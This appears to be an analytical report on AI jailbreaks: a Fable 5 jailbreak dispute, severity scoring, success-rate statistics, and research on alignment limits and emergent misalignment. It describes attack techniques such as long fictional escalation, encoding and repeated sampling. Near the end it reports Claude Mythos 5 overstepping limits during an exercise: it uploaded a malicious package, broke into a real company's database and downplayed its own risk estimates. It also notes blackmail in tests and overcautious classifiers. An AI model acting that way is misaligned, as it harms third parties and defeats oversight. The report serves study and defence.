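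Anthropic later tested how much the jailbreak added. Several less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Anthropic reported that all eight models it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of the exploit. About 100 security professionals similarly argued in an open letter that models like Mythos are very good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good".

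These tests showed what the jailbreak had produced, but the government seems to have been more worried about what it might produce next. Amazon's researchers used known or planted flaws, many of them easy, so weaker models were bound to do well on them too. A better test would apply the same request to code with difficult flaws that nobody had yet found, and compare Fable 5's results with those of unrestricted Mythos 5. If Fable 5 found many fewer flaws, the classifiers were still blocking the dangerous abilities. Anthropic says that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but its account of the episode describes no such comparison.

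The order is also an unreliable guide to how serious the jailbreak was, because the government had other reasons to act. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), an official told the outlet that the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own systems. That reason would apply equally without the jailbreak. The National Security Agency had already been pressing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out, partly because Anthropic had widened access to an earlier version of Mythos. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) relays a report that officials suspected a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised this in their talks about the jailbreak.

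Anthropic's relations with the government were also poor. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk after a dispute over autonomous weapons and surveillance. CyberScoop reported that Senator Mark Warner publicly questioned whether security concerns were really driving the ban. Sacks denied that the ban was connected to the earlier disputes.

### The repair and its price

Anthropic trained a new classifier on the behaviour in the Amazon report, and it now blocks that technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic gave no figure for variants of the technique. The company says the Commerce Department's testers examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

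The new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. Moussouris had predicted that the behaviour could not "meaningfully be fixed" and that any attempt would weaken the model for defenders. Anthropic blocked the technique, so her first prediction looks too strong, but the company's own account of the increase in false flags supports the second. Under Anthropic's published policy, repairing simple or already known flaws is benign work, which its classifiers are not meant to block. In a later post, Moussouris complained of "trigger-happy guardrails" that hinder defenders while the flaws remain in the code.

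The controls ended without Anthropic or the government conceding the argument about how serious the jailbreak had been. Besides changing the model, Anthropic agreed to work with officials on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models and to tell them about malicious activity. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances change or the company breaks its commitments, Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters.

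### A scale for severity

No agreed standard existed for judging a jailbreak's severity, and Anthropic blamed much of the confusion on this. Soon after Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published an early draft of one, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, on which it had been working with partners that include Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It scores a jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | What it measures | What lowers the score |
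|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Other available tools can do the same |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack it works on | It works on only one flaw |
| Ease of weaponization | How little effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack | The attacker needs great skill with language models |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could obtain the technique | A trusted reporter keeps it confidential |

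The scores add up to one of five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers can't lower the result, but they can raise it if the formula seems to underestimate the danger, for example when a narrow jailbreak reveals a critical flaw in widely used software.

A jailbreak with zero capability gain is rated CJS-0 without further scoring, however broad, easy or well known it is. If the password "marigold" were already on a public website, a bedtime story that revealed it would score zero on a scale like this, even though the model had failed to keep the secret.

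Anthropic illustrates the gate with Log4Shell, a severe flaw disclosed in December 2021 in a very common piece of software. If a jailbroken model had found it then, and no other tool could, the scale would treat the jailbreak as serious. A jailbreak that led a model to the same discovery today would score zero, because every security scanner already detects the flaw.

This makes sense for deciding how urgently to respond, since a company with several new reports should start with the one that gives attackers something new. But the scale measures danger in the world. Its ratings are rather weak evidence of how well safety training works, because a jailbreak's rating can fall from serious to zero without anyone repairing the model.

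### What a developer's scale may favour

The draft scale would have helped Anthropic in June. In the company's own tests, the Amazon jailbreak gave attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere, so it would score CJS-0 even though it took only an ordinary request. An official who believed the jailbreak opened the way to Mythos's full abilities would rate its capability gain as high. The scale makes clear that the two sides disagreed about capability gain, but they would still need to agree on what to test to settle it.

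Anthropic measures a jailbreak's capability gain against tools that are already available, including other companies' models. Each developer can then point to its rivals to argue that a jailbreak adds little, and every powerful release lowers the score of the next jailbreak. This comparison is reasonable for a single finding, since blocking one model does little good if five others will answer. Across the industry, though, it could excuse developers for treating fewer and fewer jailbreaks as serious. Comparing each jailbreak with a fixed baseline as well as the current one would partly fix this.

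The developer also tends to have the best access for measuring the gain, since outsiders usually can't use the unrestricted model. In mid-June, Moussouris seemed to be the only outside expert who had read the Amazon report. Discoverability creates another incentive, because a jailbreak that a trusted reporter keeps secret can score lower than the same jailbreak on a public forum. This is a fair measure of immediate risk, but it also rewards the kind of disclosure that companies prefer.

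Some features of Anthropic's draft work against the company's interest. Reviewers can raise a score but not lower it, and one permitted reason for raising it is that a fix is unlikely soon, which developers might prefer to treat as an excuse. Anthropic has also invited criticism of the draft and involved the company whose report caused the trouble. The scores would be much more credible if an independent body could test the unrestricted model.

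### How people report jailbreaks

Anthropic now accepts reports of possible cybersecurity jailbreaks in Fable 5 through HackerOne, a website where companies receive reports of security flaws. It is also setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. When Anthropic brought the model back on 1 July, nobody had found a universal jailbreak, but the company expected someone eventually would.

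Other companies treat jailbreak reports differently. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for a universal jailbreak that would get its ChatGPT agent to answer ten questions about biological and chemical dangers, but required participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Google left jailbreaks out of the AI bug bounty it launched that October and asked people to report them through its products' feedback buttons. It argued that fixing a jailbreak, unlike fixing an ordinary software bug, takes long-term work on the model.

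How a company collects reports of jailbreaks affects what becomes public. Confidential reports give the company time to fix a problem before others copy the attack, but outsiders can't check whether it did. A feedback button is easy to use, but it gives a researcher little reason to spend a week documenting an attack.

### Looser biology filters

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, because its tests suggested that the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. Blocked questions went to a less capable model, so people asking about their lab results or a biology lesson got weaker answers. On 7 August, Anthropic released a retrained classifier that reduced these handovers by about 85% in the company's tests.

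Anthropic was therefore willing to answer most of the questions the old filter had caught. An attacker who got past that filter would usually have gained nothing dangerous. Success rates against the two versions would also be hard to compare, because an answer to a test question about a harmless topic could count as a jailbreak in July but not in August.

Anthropic still blocks requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, so Fable 5 is unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development. The company plans to give access to researchers after checking who they are, which would make posing as a vaccine researcher much less useful.

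### A journalist's jailbreak in October

In October 2026 the online publication Transformer showed that a patient user could still get an older Claude model to plan election manipulation. An anonymous source described the approach, and the journalist Chris Stokel-Walker repeated it on a new account with Claude Opus 4.6, which was still available to paying customers. The conversation began with an alternative history of Iceland and moved over several days to modern American elections. After almost 50,000 words, the model had written an 11-page plan for discouraging people from voting in the midterms. The plan included 135 fake TikTok personas, 3,000 commenting accounts and three named target cities.

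The method was the familiar mix of fiction and gradual escalation, but the time it took is more surprising. Many tests of escalation use fewer than ten messages, and a model that refuses throughout such a test may still comply after several days.

Stokel-Walker notes that Anthropic had tested newer models on simulated influence operations that unfolded over several messages. Sonnet 4.6 responded appropriately in 90% of them and Opus 4.7 in 94%. Those figures don't apply to Opus 4.6. They are also consistent with the journalist's result, because even at 94% about one test in 17 goes wrong, and a determined user can keep starting again.

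One successful conversation can't show how often the method works or whether the plan was any good. Nobody tried the plan, and political operatives were running networks of fake accounts long before chatbots could advise them. Anthropic's severity scale would not help, since it covers only cybersecurity. The most useful missing fact is whether other accounts led Claude along a similar path, which the company could check by searching its logs.

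Journalists can run a test like this only on models they are allowed to use. Anthropic released Mythos 5 only to selected partners, so most public information about the model's safeguards comes from the company and the testers it chooses.

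## What success rates and attack counts can show

The public learns of a jailbreak only if somebody notices it and reports it. The number of successes on record for a tactic therefore depends on three things:

recorded successes = attempts × success rate × chance that someone notices a success

Suppose attackers use two tactics against the same chatbot:

| | Tactic A | Tactic B |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 10,000 | 500 |
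| Success rate | 2% | 40% |
| Successes | 200 | 200 |
| Chance that someone notices | 90% | 10% |
| Recorded successes | 180 | 20 |

A and B succeed equally often, although A looks nine times as serious in the record. B is 20 times as likely to work on any one attempt, so if the developer blocks A and its users switch to B, those users will succeed 4,000 times instead of 200.

Not every kind of evidence contains both success rates and attack counts. Contest organisers log every attempt, so they know the success rate. Forum collections leave out most failures, and company threat reports include only what investigators noticed. The chat-log study by Creo and colleagues relied on toxicity labels, so polite jailbreaks had almost no chance of being counted.

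A company can estimate how often it notices jailbreaks by having testers plant attacks in its traffic and counting how many its monitors catch. The estimate applies only to attacks the testers know how to make.

### What repeated attempts add

Most attackers can try more than once. If every attempt has the same chance of success, p, and the attempts are independent, then:

chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

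If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 60% after 90 attempts and 98% after 392. A published success rate therefore means little unless the researchers say how many attempts they allowed.

Chouldechova and colleagues found an example in an earlier paper, which reported that changing a model's settings succeeded on 89% of requests, while an attack using computer-generated text succeeded on 31%. The paper concluded that the first method was more effective, but that method had 392 chances to produce a harmful answer to each request, compared with one for the second.

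They also tested the effect of repetition alone by sending 160 unaltered requests to a small Llama 2 model 50 times each, at a setting that makes its choice of words unusually random. At least one answer counted as a success for 83% of the requests. In an earlier comparison that allowed about as many tries, the best of 17 jailbreaks had reached 88% on the same model. The two studies used different judges, so the five-point gap is uncertain, but much of that jailbreak's success rate may have come from repeated tries.

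Real attempts are not independent trials with the same chance of success, partly because some requests are much harder to jailbreak than others. Suppose single attempts succeed 1% of the time on average. If every request has a 1% chance, 100 attempts at each will succeed at least once on 63% of the requests. If one request in ten has a 10% chance and the rest have none, the average is still 1%, but 100 attempts at each will succeed on only 10% of the requests.

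Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, tried to account for this variation. They assumed that the requests' success chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. For large numbers of attempts, this leads to a simple rule:

share unbroken after N attempts = share unbroken after n attempts × (n ÷ N)^α

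The exponent α is smaller when more of the requests have a near-zero chance of success. If 30% of requests remain unbroken after 100 attempts and α is 0.4, about 12% will remain unbroken after 1,000.

The researchers tested the rule on 159 harmful requests, with three attacks and two models. Using 100 attempts per request, they predicted the success rate after 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12 points when they applied the simple formula to each request separately. The formula usually predicts too few successes because it assumes that a request that failed in all 100 attempts will never succeed.

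The rule may not hold far beyond the tested range. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) found that success under repeated attempts doesn't follow a fixed power law, and that the hardest prompts in a finite test set affect the shape of the curve.

An attacker's own attempts also affect one another. Rewording a request after reading a refusal may raise the chance of success, but refusals left in the conversation may lower it. The company may also close the account. The simple formula works best when someone repeatedly sends the same prompt, each time in a new conversation.

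An attacker who can keep retrying may need only one success, but someone who builds a product on a jailbreak needs a prompt that works every time. *The Great Pretender* (2026) measures this second kind of success, which has probability p^k for a prompt that works with probability p on each of k attempts. A prompt that works 40% of the time has a 92% chance of working at least once in five attempts, but only a 1% chance of working in all five.

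### What zero successes mean

Suppose testers attack a chatbot 3,000 times and never succeed. The true success rate could still be above zero. To find a 95% upper bound, one looks for the rate at which 3,000 straight failures would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^3,000 = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.001

The upper bound on the success rate is about 0.1% per attempt, which can be estimated by dividing 3 by the number of failed attempts. A popular chatbot could receive a million attempts, and at a rate of 0.1%, 1,000 of them would succeed.

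The bound also assumes that the attempts are independent, which matters a great deal if a few people made all of them. If 30 testers made 100 attempts each, the 3,000 attempts may contain only 30 people's worth of ideas. The sample for estimating what share of similar attackers could break the system in 100 attempts is 30 people, and the upper bound on that share is about 9.5%.

The bound applies only to attackers like those in the test. If all the testers wrote in English, their failures don't show whether attacks in Zulu would work. No formula can correct for this, because there is no data on attacks that nobody tried.

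### Forecasting failures too rare to see

A tester who records only success or failure can't tell how close a refused prompt came to working. A model may refuse two prompts on the first try, although one would work once in 50 tries and the other once in a billion. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) used such differences to predict failures that had not yet happened.

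They measured each prompt's "elicitation probability", the chance that it produces the harmful output. They then looked at how the highest of these probabilities grew as they examined more prompts. On a suitable scale the growth is close to a straight line, which they extended to much larger numbers. The scale is:

score = −ln(−ln(elicitation probability))

Suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 typically has a score of −2, or a probability of 0.06%, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a score of −1.5, or 1.1%. Each tenfold increase in prompts adds 0.5 to the score, so the forecast for the riskiest prompt in 100,000 is −0.5, or 19%. A test of 1,000 prompts might well produce no successes, yet the developer could use it to forecast a serious problem at larger scale.

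Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tested this on requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 prompts for each. The researchers fitted the line to the ten riskiest prompts in a small sample and compared the forecast with the results from a larger one. Across all settings, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. This rose to 86% when they used 900 prompts to forecast the riskiest of 90,000.

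A factor of ten is a wide margin, since a forecast of 1% would count as accurate if the truth were 0.1% or 10%. The average error across all settings was about fiftyfold, so some misses were far larger, although most of the probabilities involved were tiny. The method tended to err on the safe side, underestimating the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts instead of the riskiest few.

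Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which is quick to compute but misses answers that give the same information in other ways. In a smaller test, the researchers sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a telling keyword. In 75% of cases, they correctly forecast whether the riskiest prompt would work more than half the time.

The researchers also calculated the risk from many weak prompts together. If each prompt has its own chance of success, the chance of at least one success is:

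1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

This can be high even when no single prompt works often. A company that searches only for one reliable jailbreak could overlook it.

The method improves on counting zeros but has the same main weakness. In each test, the large sample came from the same source as the small one and was at most 1,000 times as big. Jones and colleagues did not test attackers who adapt to the model, so the forecasts are better suited to a stream of similar requests than to a determined person looking for a new attack.

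### Answers that count as successes but help nobody

All these calculations depend on how researchers decide which attempts succeeded. Many early researchers counted any answer that wasn't a refusal as a success. By that standard, an attack would count as successful even if a chatbot guarding the password "marigold" responded to a request for a gatekeeper story with three paragraphs of gibberish.

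Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, showed how misleading this was for the models of the time. One earlier paper had reported a 43% success rate against GPT-4 from simply translating requests into Scots Gaelic. When Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce the result, the answers were mostly vague or incoherent. They built a test of 313 forbidden requests and scored each answer for how much it would help an attacker:

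score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) ÷ 2

"Refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and the other two ratings, for how specific and how convincing the answer is, run from 0 to 1. An answer rated 0.2 for being specific and 0.6 for being convincing would score 0.4. A refusal and an empty answer both score 0.

The researchers compared this scoring with the median ratings of five people on 1,361 answers. A search for refusal phrases overestimated the answers' harmfulness by 0.48 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, while their own method was off by only 0.01. They then tried 37 jailbreaks on three models, and only two of the jailbreaks averaged above 0.5 on GPT-4o. But choosing the best jailbreak for each request raised the average to 0.95, so an attacker who tried many jailbreaks on each request could still get harmful answers to nearly all of them.

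The choice of judge can reverse a ranking of attacks. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* tested eight attacks on three small models. Translation into rare languages ranked first, with a success rate of 96.0%, when the researchers searched for refusal phrases, but last, with 2.7%, when a language model applied the StrongREJECT instructions. Many of the responses counted as successes only translated the request back into English. Which judge is strictest also depends on the attack. A fiction-based attack had a success rate of 0% under a third judge but 37.3% under the StrongREJECT instructions.

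A judge's errors add up over repeated attempts. A judge that mistakes 1% of refusals for successes has a 63% chance of making that mistake at least once in 100 refusals. When the same researchers sent Llama 2 each of 50 plain requests 100 times, the phrase search counted at least one success for every request. Judging by the StrongREJECT instructions gave at least one success for half of the requests, and one researcher's informal reading put the figure at about 42%. Even the lower figures are notable, because the model had refused all 50 requests when asked once.

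An imperfect judge can also create a difference between two models that are equally safe. Chouldechova and colleagues give the formula:

measured rate = true rate × share of real successes caught + (1 − true rate) × share of failures wrongly passed

In their example, the true success rate of attacks is 50% on both models, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each but makes different mistakes. On the first model, it catches 76% of the successes and counts 16% of the failures as successes, so the measured rate is 46%. On the second, it catches 90% of the successes and counts 30% of the failures as successes, so the measured rate is 60%. Someone comparing the measured rates would wrongly conclude that the first model was safer.

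Some of the requests in these tests were not harmful. In one set of 160, Chouldechova and colleagues found questions about how subscriptions to adult websites work. Of ten requests about political activities, only one clearly broke OpenAI's rules. A model that answers a harmless request has not failed, even if a judge counts the answer as a successful attack.

### How much ability a jailbroken model keeps

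A jailbreak may lead to useless answers by making the model less capable, which is a separate problem from a bad judge. Souly and colleagues tested this by using their 37 jailbreaks on a model without safety training, which would answer anyway, and on GPT-4o with harmless exam questions. In both cases, the jailbreaks that best prevented refusals tended to reduce answer quality the most. Later researchers named this loss the "jailbreak tax".

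For a while, this was some comfort to developers, since an attacker who got past the safeguards would be talking to a worse model. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, found that the comfort was fading. They took 28 jailbreaks from bug bounties, expert testers and research papers, and applied them to five sets of harmless biology questions. They tried ten ways of asking for the answer and kept the best result for each jailbreak, as a determined attacker would. Their main measure was:

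relative loss = (accuracy without jailbreak − accuracy with jailbreak) ÷ accuracy without jailbreak

When jailbroken, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average (20.4 percentage points), and Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting lost 7.7% (7.1 points). Much of the difference came from disguised requests, which weaker models often failed to decode. Even when jailbroken, Opus 4.6 at this setting did better on every set of questions than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak.

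The loss was larger on questions that need reasoning. Across all the models, it averaged 21.8% on the test that depends most on reasoning and 12.0% on the one that depends least. In a small pilot, a version of Opus 4.6 without the usual refusals lost 40% on a biology task it carried out as an agent. An attacker who needs help with a long project may therefore lose more than the headline figure.

The questions were also multiple-choice, so the scores understate how much ability the model lost. With four options, a model that had lost all its ability would still get about 25% right by guessing. If it had scored 80% without the jailbreak, its measured loss would be only 69%. The study covers only one company's models and assumes that ability on harmless biology carries over to harmful requests.

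Most of the 28 jailbreaks also couldn't get past Anthropic's classifiers at the time. One automated attack that could got 92% to 100% of 25 harmful biology requests past them, depending on the model. This attack reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only 2% at the highest reasoning setting. Zhu and colleagues reasonably conclude that developers shouldn't count on jailbreaks making a model less capable.

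As this loss shrinks, a recorded success becomes more serious even if the success rate stays the same. When an attack succeeded 5% of the time in 2023, the answers counted as successes may often have been nonsense. The same rate on a current model could mean a competent answer one time in 20.

### Whether any amount of training could bring the rate to zero

In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) argued mathematically that some jailbreaks will always remain. They proved that, under certain assumptions, if a model has any chance of behaving badly, some prompt can make the bad behaviour dominate, and the prompt needn't be very long.

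They treat the model as a mixture of two sources of text:

model = α × badly behaved part + (1 − α) × well-behaved part

Safety training makes α, the weight of the bad part, small, but a prompt can change the odds between the two parts. Suppose α is one in 1,000, so the odds of the bad part to the good part are 1 to 999. If an attacker writes a sentence that the bad part is 20 times as likely to produce as the good part, the odds rise to 20 to 999. After three such sentences they are 8,000 to 999, and the model mostly continues like the bad part.

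The general result is that a prompt of this many sentences is enough:

length = (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4) ÷ β

Here ε is how close the model's behaviour must come to that of the bad part, and β measures how strongly each sentence favours the bad part. In the example, β is ln 20, or about 3. With ε = 0.01, the formula gives 4.3 sentences. If further training makes α 1,000 times smaller, the result rises to 6.6. Because the length grows with the logarithm of 1/α, even very thorough suppression adds only a few sentences to the required length.

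The researchers tried this on a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. They trained a copy to be disagreeable, used it as a stand-in for the bad part, and fed its sentences to the original. The original became disagreeable too after about three sentences, roughly as the formula predicted. An opening instruction to behave well delayed this by about one sentence.

The proof assumes that the model has some small chance of behaving badly, that the bad part stays bad whatever the prompt contains, and that each further sentence adds evidence for the bad part. The first assumption is easy to meet because language models give almost every possible text some tiny probability. The other two are more demanding, and safety training could undermine the third. Qi and colleagues trained a model on answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals, which in effect raised the probability of harmful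 text under the well-behaved part. Such text would then be weaker evidence for the bad part, and β would fall.

A prompt that exists may also be hard to find. Wolf and colleagues built theirs by sampling from the bad part of the model. A real attacker can't do that, though their experiment shows that an attacker could sample from a retrained copy instead. Their guarantee also covers only the model's next sentence, and dangerous instructions are much longer. They acknowledge both limits. They also assume that a prompt can be as long as necessary, but the required prompts are so short that a model's length limit would seldom block them.

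*Mission Impossible* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion from different assumptions. It proves that even if an attacker can shift the model's output only by a limited amount, a jailbreak is very likely to exist unless the model starts out extremely safe. That exception makes the result more hopeful for developers than Wolf and colleagues' result, in which a smaller α only makes the necessary prompt longer.

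Neither result covers a separate classifier that blocks the answer. Wolf and colleagues consider a system that generates several answers and picks the best-behaved, which lengthens the necessary prompt only slightly, but this system must always return one of them. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) proves that, given standard assumptions from cryptography, some harmful prompts can get past any filter that runs in a reasonable time. However, the proof uses specially constructed models, in one case a model that shares a secret key with the attacker, which an ordinary chatbot does not do with its users.

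Experiments offer more direct evidence about filters. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) tested a range of current models with filters of increasing strength, and some harmful output always remained. However, it identified harmful output by keywords, so some of the remaining answers may have been of no use to anyone.

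## Whether a jailbreak reveals a model's values

A developer can know how often a model's refusals fail without knowing why they fail. If a chatbot gives away the password "marigold" in a bedtime story, it may have learned only a shallow habit of keeping the secret, misjudged what the user wanted, or been writing as a gatekeeper who talks too much. These explanations have different implications for alignment, which is how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend, including in situations they never tested. In this debate, a model's "values" are the outcomes it consistently favours, and the word doesn't imply that the model feels anything.

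### Three explanations

The philosopher Raphaël Millière argues in *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* (2025) that most attacks exploit conflicts between norms, such as being helpful and avoiding harm. This resembles the competing objectives explanation, but Millière adds a comparison with people, who can stop and think about which norm matters more in a particular case. He argues that language models can't do this, and that training gives them only shallow habits. *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (2026) goes further and argues that alignment training selects for conditional compliance and cannot instil norms at all.

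The best argument for this shallow-training view is that some jailbreaks work without giving the model any good reason to comply. An honest bank clerk might give a customer's password to a caller who convincingly pretends to be that customer, but not to one who just asks to hear it in a bedtime story.

Others treat resistance to attackers as a separate problem. *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (Christiano, 2018) calls an AI aligned if it is trying to do what its operator wants, and such a system can still be wrong about the facts. Similarly, the clerk who is fooled by the caller isn't corrupt. A chatbot is in a worse position than the clerk because it usually can't check who is asking and may remember nothing of earlier conversations, so an attacker can try a hundred lies without the chatbot recognizing the repeated attempts.

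A third explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to write as all kinds of characters, and later training only makes the helpful assistant the default. A jailbreak would then change which character the model plays. *Role Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes chatbots in roughly these terms, and the Assistant Axis builds on a similar picture. Anthropic has given a similar explanation for Claude's use of blackmail in tests. The company concluded that the behavior originally came from internet text portraying AI as evil and bent on self-preservation, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*.

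The three views predict different results:

| Test | Shallow training | False belief | Change of character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reword the attack but keep its claims | Success rate may change a lot | Success rate changes little | Depends on whether the wording suits another character |
| Tell the model the truth | It often keeps helping | It stops helping | Depends on whether the character would mind |
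| Ask about something unrelated during the attack | It answers as usual | It answers as usual | It answers in character |

More than one view may be right, since different attacks can work for different reasons.

### Attacks that contain no lie

Many successful attacks don't tell the model anything false. Dictating the opening of the reply, banning the usual wording of refusals and encoding a request in Base64 make no claims about the user or the world, so a false belief can't easily explain why they work. The Wharton persuasion experiments are also hard to explain by false beliefs, because compliance varied enormously among control prompts that asked about the same drug. The prompts made slightly different claims, but those differences should hardly have changed a careful judgement that much.

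When a jailbreak works through an invented profession or a split task, the model's false beliefs explain its compliance better than its values do. Many of the tasks in the Claude Code espionage campaign would have been legitimate work for the security company the operators claimed to represent, so even a model with excellent values might have helped them.

Models sometimes comply with a jailbreak even though their activations resemble those for harmful requests they refuse. The jailbreak may still have deceived them, because the resemblance shows only that they registered the kind of request. A pharmacist who answers a nurse's question about lethal doses knows the subject is dangerous and still expects the answer to protect patients.

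### Compliant models and hostile models

If complying with harmful requests reflected bad values, we would expect models trained to comply to behave badly in other ways too. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) made a comparison of this kind in *Emergent Misalignment*. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with security flaws without mentioning them. They then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do if it ruled the world.

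The model trained on flawed code gave misaligned answers to eight selected questions about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave almost none. Some answers proposed that AI should enslave humans, and others gave dangerous advice to a user who was bored. Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same flawed code when the user had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as a security class.

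The researchers also trained "jailbroken" models on data in which 2% of the examples showed the assistant complying with a harmful request. These models accepted far more harmful requests than the insecure-code models, which usually refused them, but they rarely gave hostile answers to the open-ended questions. So compliance with harmful requests and broad hostility can each occur largely without the other.

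The basic effect also appears in other models. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) used the same code and the same eight questions on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two large Qwen models, with 30 answers per question. Alignment scores fell in all four models after training on insecure code.

These results fit the character view fairly well. A malicious assistant would secretly supply flawed code, but supplying it to a security class shows no malice, so the training may have taught the model what sort of character it was. Training on compliance might instead produce an obliging character with no ill will. However, Betley and colleagues changed the models' weights, while an ordinary jailbreak changes only the prompt, so their experiment is indirect evidence about jailbreaks.

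### Three ways to remove refusals

Models described as "compliant" can also be quite different internally. In *Behind Harmful Compliance*, Kabir and Tiganj (2026) removed refusals from Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B in three ways. They rewarded a model for answers that a judge model rated as harmful, trained it to copy harmful answers written in advance, or edited its weights to suppress the refusal direction. They call all three methods jailbreaks, although each one changes the weights. Each method brought the models close to the maximum harmfulness score of 5.

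The researchers then asked each model to judge harmful requests instead of answering them. In a separate test, they added an instruction to first consider whether the request was unsafe and whether a safe assistant should refuse. They also tried to repair the models by restoring the original refusal signal while the models ran.

| How refusals were removed | Judgement of harmful requests | Harmfulness after reflection, Qwen | Harmfulness after reflection, Llama | Effect of restoring the refusal signal |
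|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarding harmful answers | About as good as before | 5.0 → 1.0 | 5.0 → 2.7 | Partial repair |
| Copying harmful answers | Collapsed | 4.8 → 4.1 | 4.9 → 2.5 | No repair |
| Suppressing the refusal direction | Worse in Qwen, nearly intact in Llama | Moderate drop | Larger drop | Strong repair |

The reward-trained Qwen received the maximum score for answering harmful requests, but adding one instruction lowered its score to the minimum. It had evidently kept the ability to apply the safety rules. This is evidence against the strongest version of the shallow-training view, in which models lack that ability, but it fits a weaker version in which they have the ability and don't reliably use it. The character view can also explain the result, because the instruction mentioned a safe assistant and may have prompted the model to act like one.

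Kabir and Tiganj conclude that models trained to copy harmful answers do not respond to reflection. That is true of Qwen, but the Llama version's score fell by 2.4 points, slightly more than the reward-trained Llama's. The copying had also badly damaged the Llama model, whose score on a school mathematics test dropped from 76.9% to 2.4%, so some of its safer answers may just have been poor ones. The damage may come from the training settings, because the copying used a learning rate (which controls the size of each adjustment to the weights) 100 times as high as the reward training did. The researchers acknowledge that the settings don't match and that they did not repeat the training to check for chance variation.

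The reward-trained models also became indiscriminately agreeable. They claimed to have done things they couldn't do, and made up information about things that don't exist. Llama did this on 16% of test questions before the training and 97% afterwards, and Qwen went from 61% to 99%. A short round of further training reduced Llama's rate to 2% and Qwen's to 79%, but both models remained almost as willing to answer harmful requests. This suggests that, at least in Llama, the reward training didn't create a single yes-man character, because honesty about its limits returned with little change in its refusals.

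The models' self-reports were not a useful guide to whether they would refuse harmful requests. The altered Qwen models generally rated themselves very likely to refuse, while the unaltered Llama, which mostly refused, described itself as more likely to comply than a typical safe assistant.

### Correcting a false belief

The most direct test of the false-belief view is to correct the belief and see whether the behaviour changes. In September 2026 Anthropic published experiments that did this for incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during hacking exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In the most worrying case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model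 used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.

No user was attacking the model. But the false assurance resembled a common jailbreak, in which the attacker presents everything as a simulation.

In July, Anthropic explained the incidents by saying that the models falsely believed they were in a simulation, since they kept referring to their surroundings as simulated. It withdrew that explanation in September. When researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence one piece at a time, the copies classified 79% of it as coming from real systems. During the incident, only about 1% of the model's actions were followed by a clear identification of incoming evidence as real.

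The researchers next returned to the point where the model was about to commit to the PyPI plan, edited the evidence and let the model continue. With stronger signs of a real target, it noted that the target might be real in about 88% of runs, up from about 11%, but it still took actions outside the exercise in roughly 45% of runs, about as often as before. Only an unambiguous statement that the target was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route, and in 22% of those runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

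A false belief excuses harmful conduct only if the belief is strong enough. One can compare the value of finishing the task with:

expected harm = chance that the target is real × harm if it is real

If finishing an exercise is worth 1 unit and attacking a real company does 100 units of harm, anyone who weighed them that way would stop once the chance of a real target exceeded 1%. In one case, the researchers asked Mythos 5 for this chance, and it answered 5%. When they asked why it was continuing, it lowered the figure to 1–2% or less. Across all cases where the model admitted that harm was possible and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it went back to claiming certainty that it would do no harm in 56% and stopped or scaled back in 7%. This looks more like giving too little weight to other people's losses than like an honest mistake.

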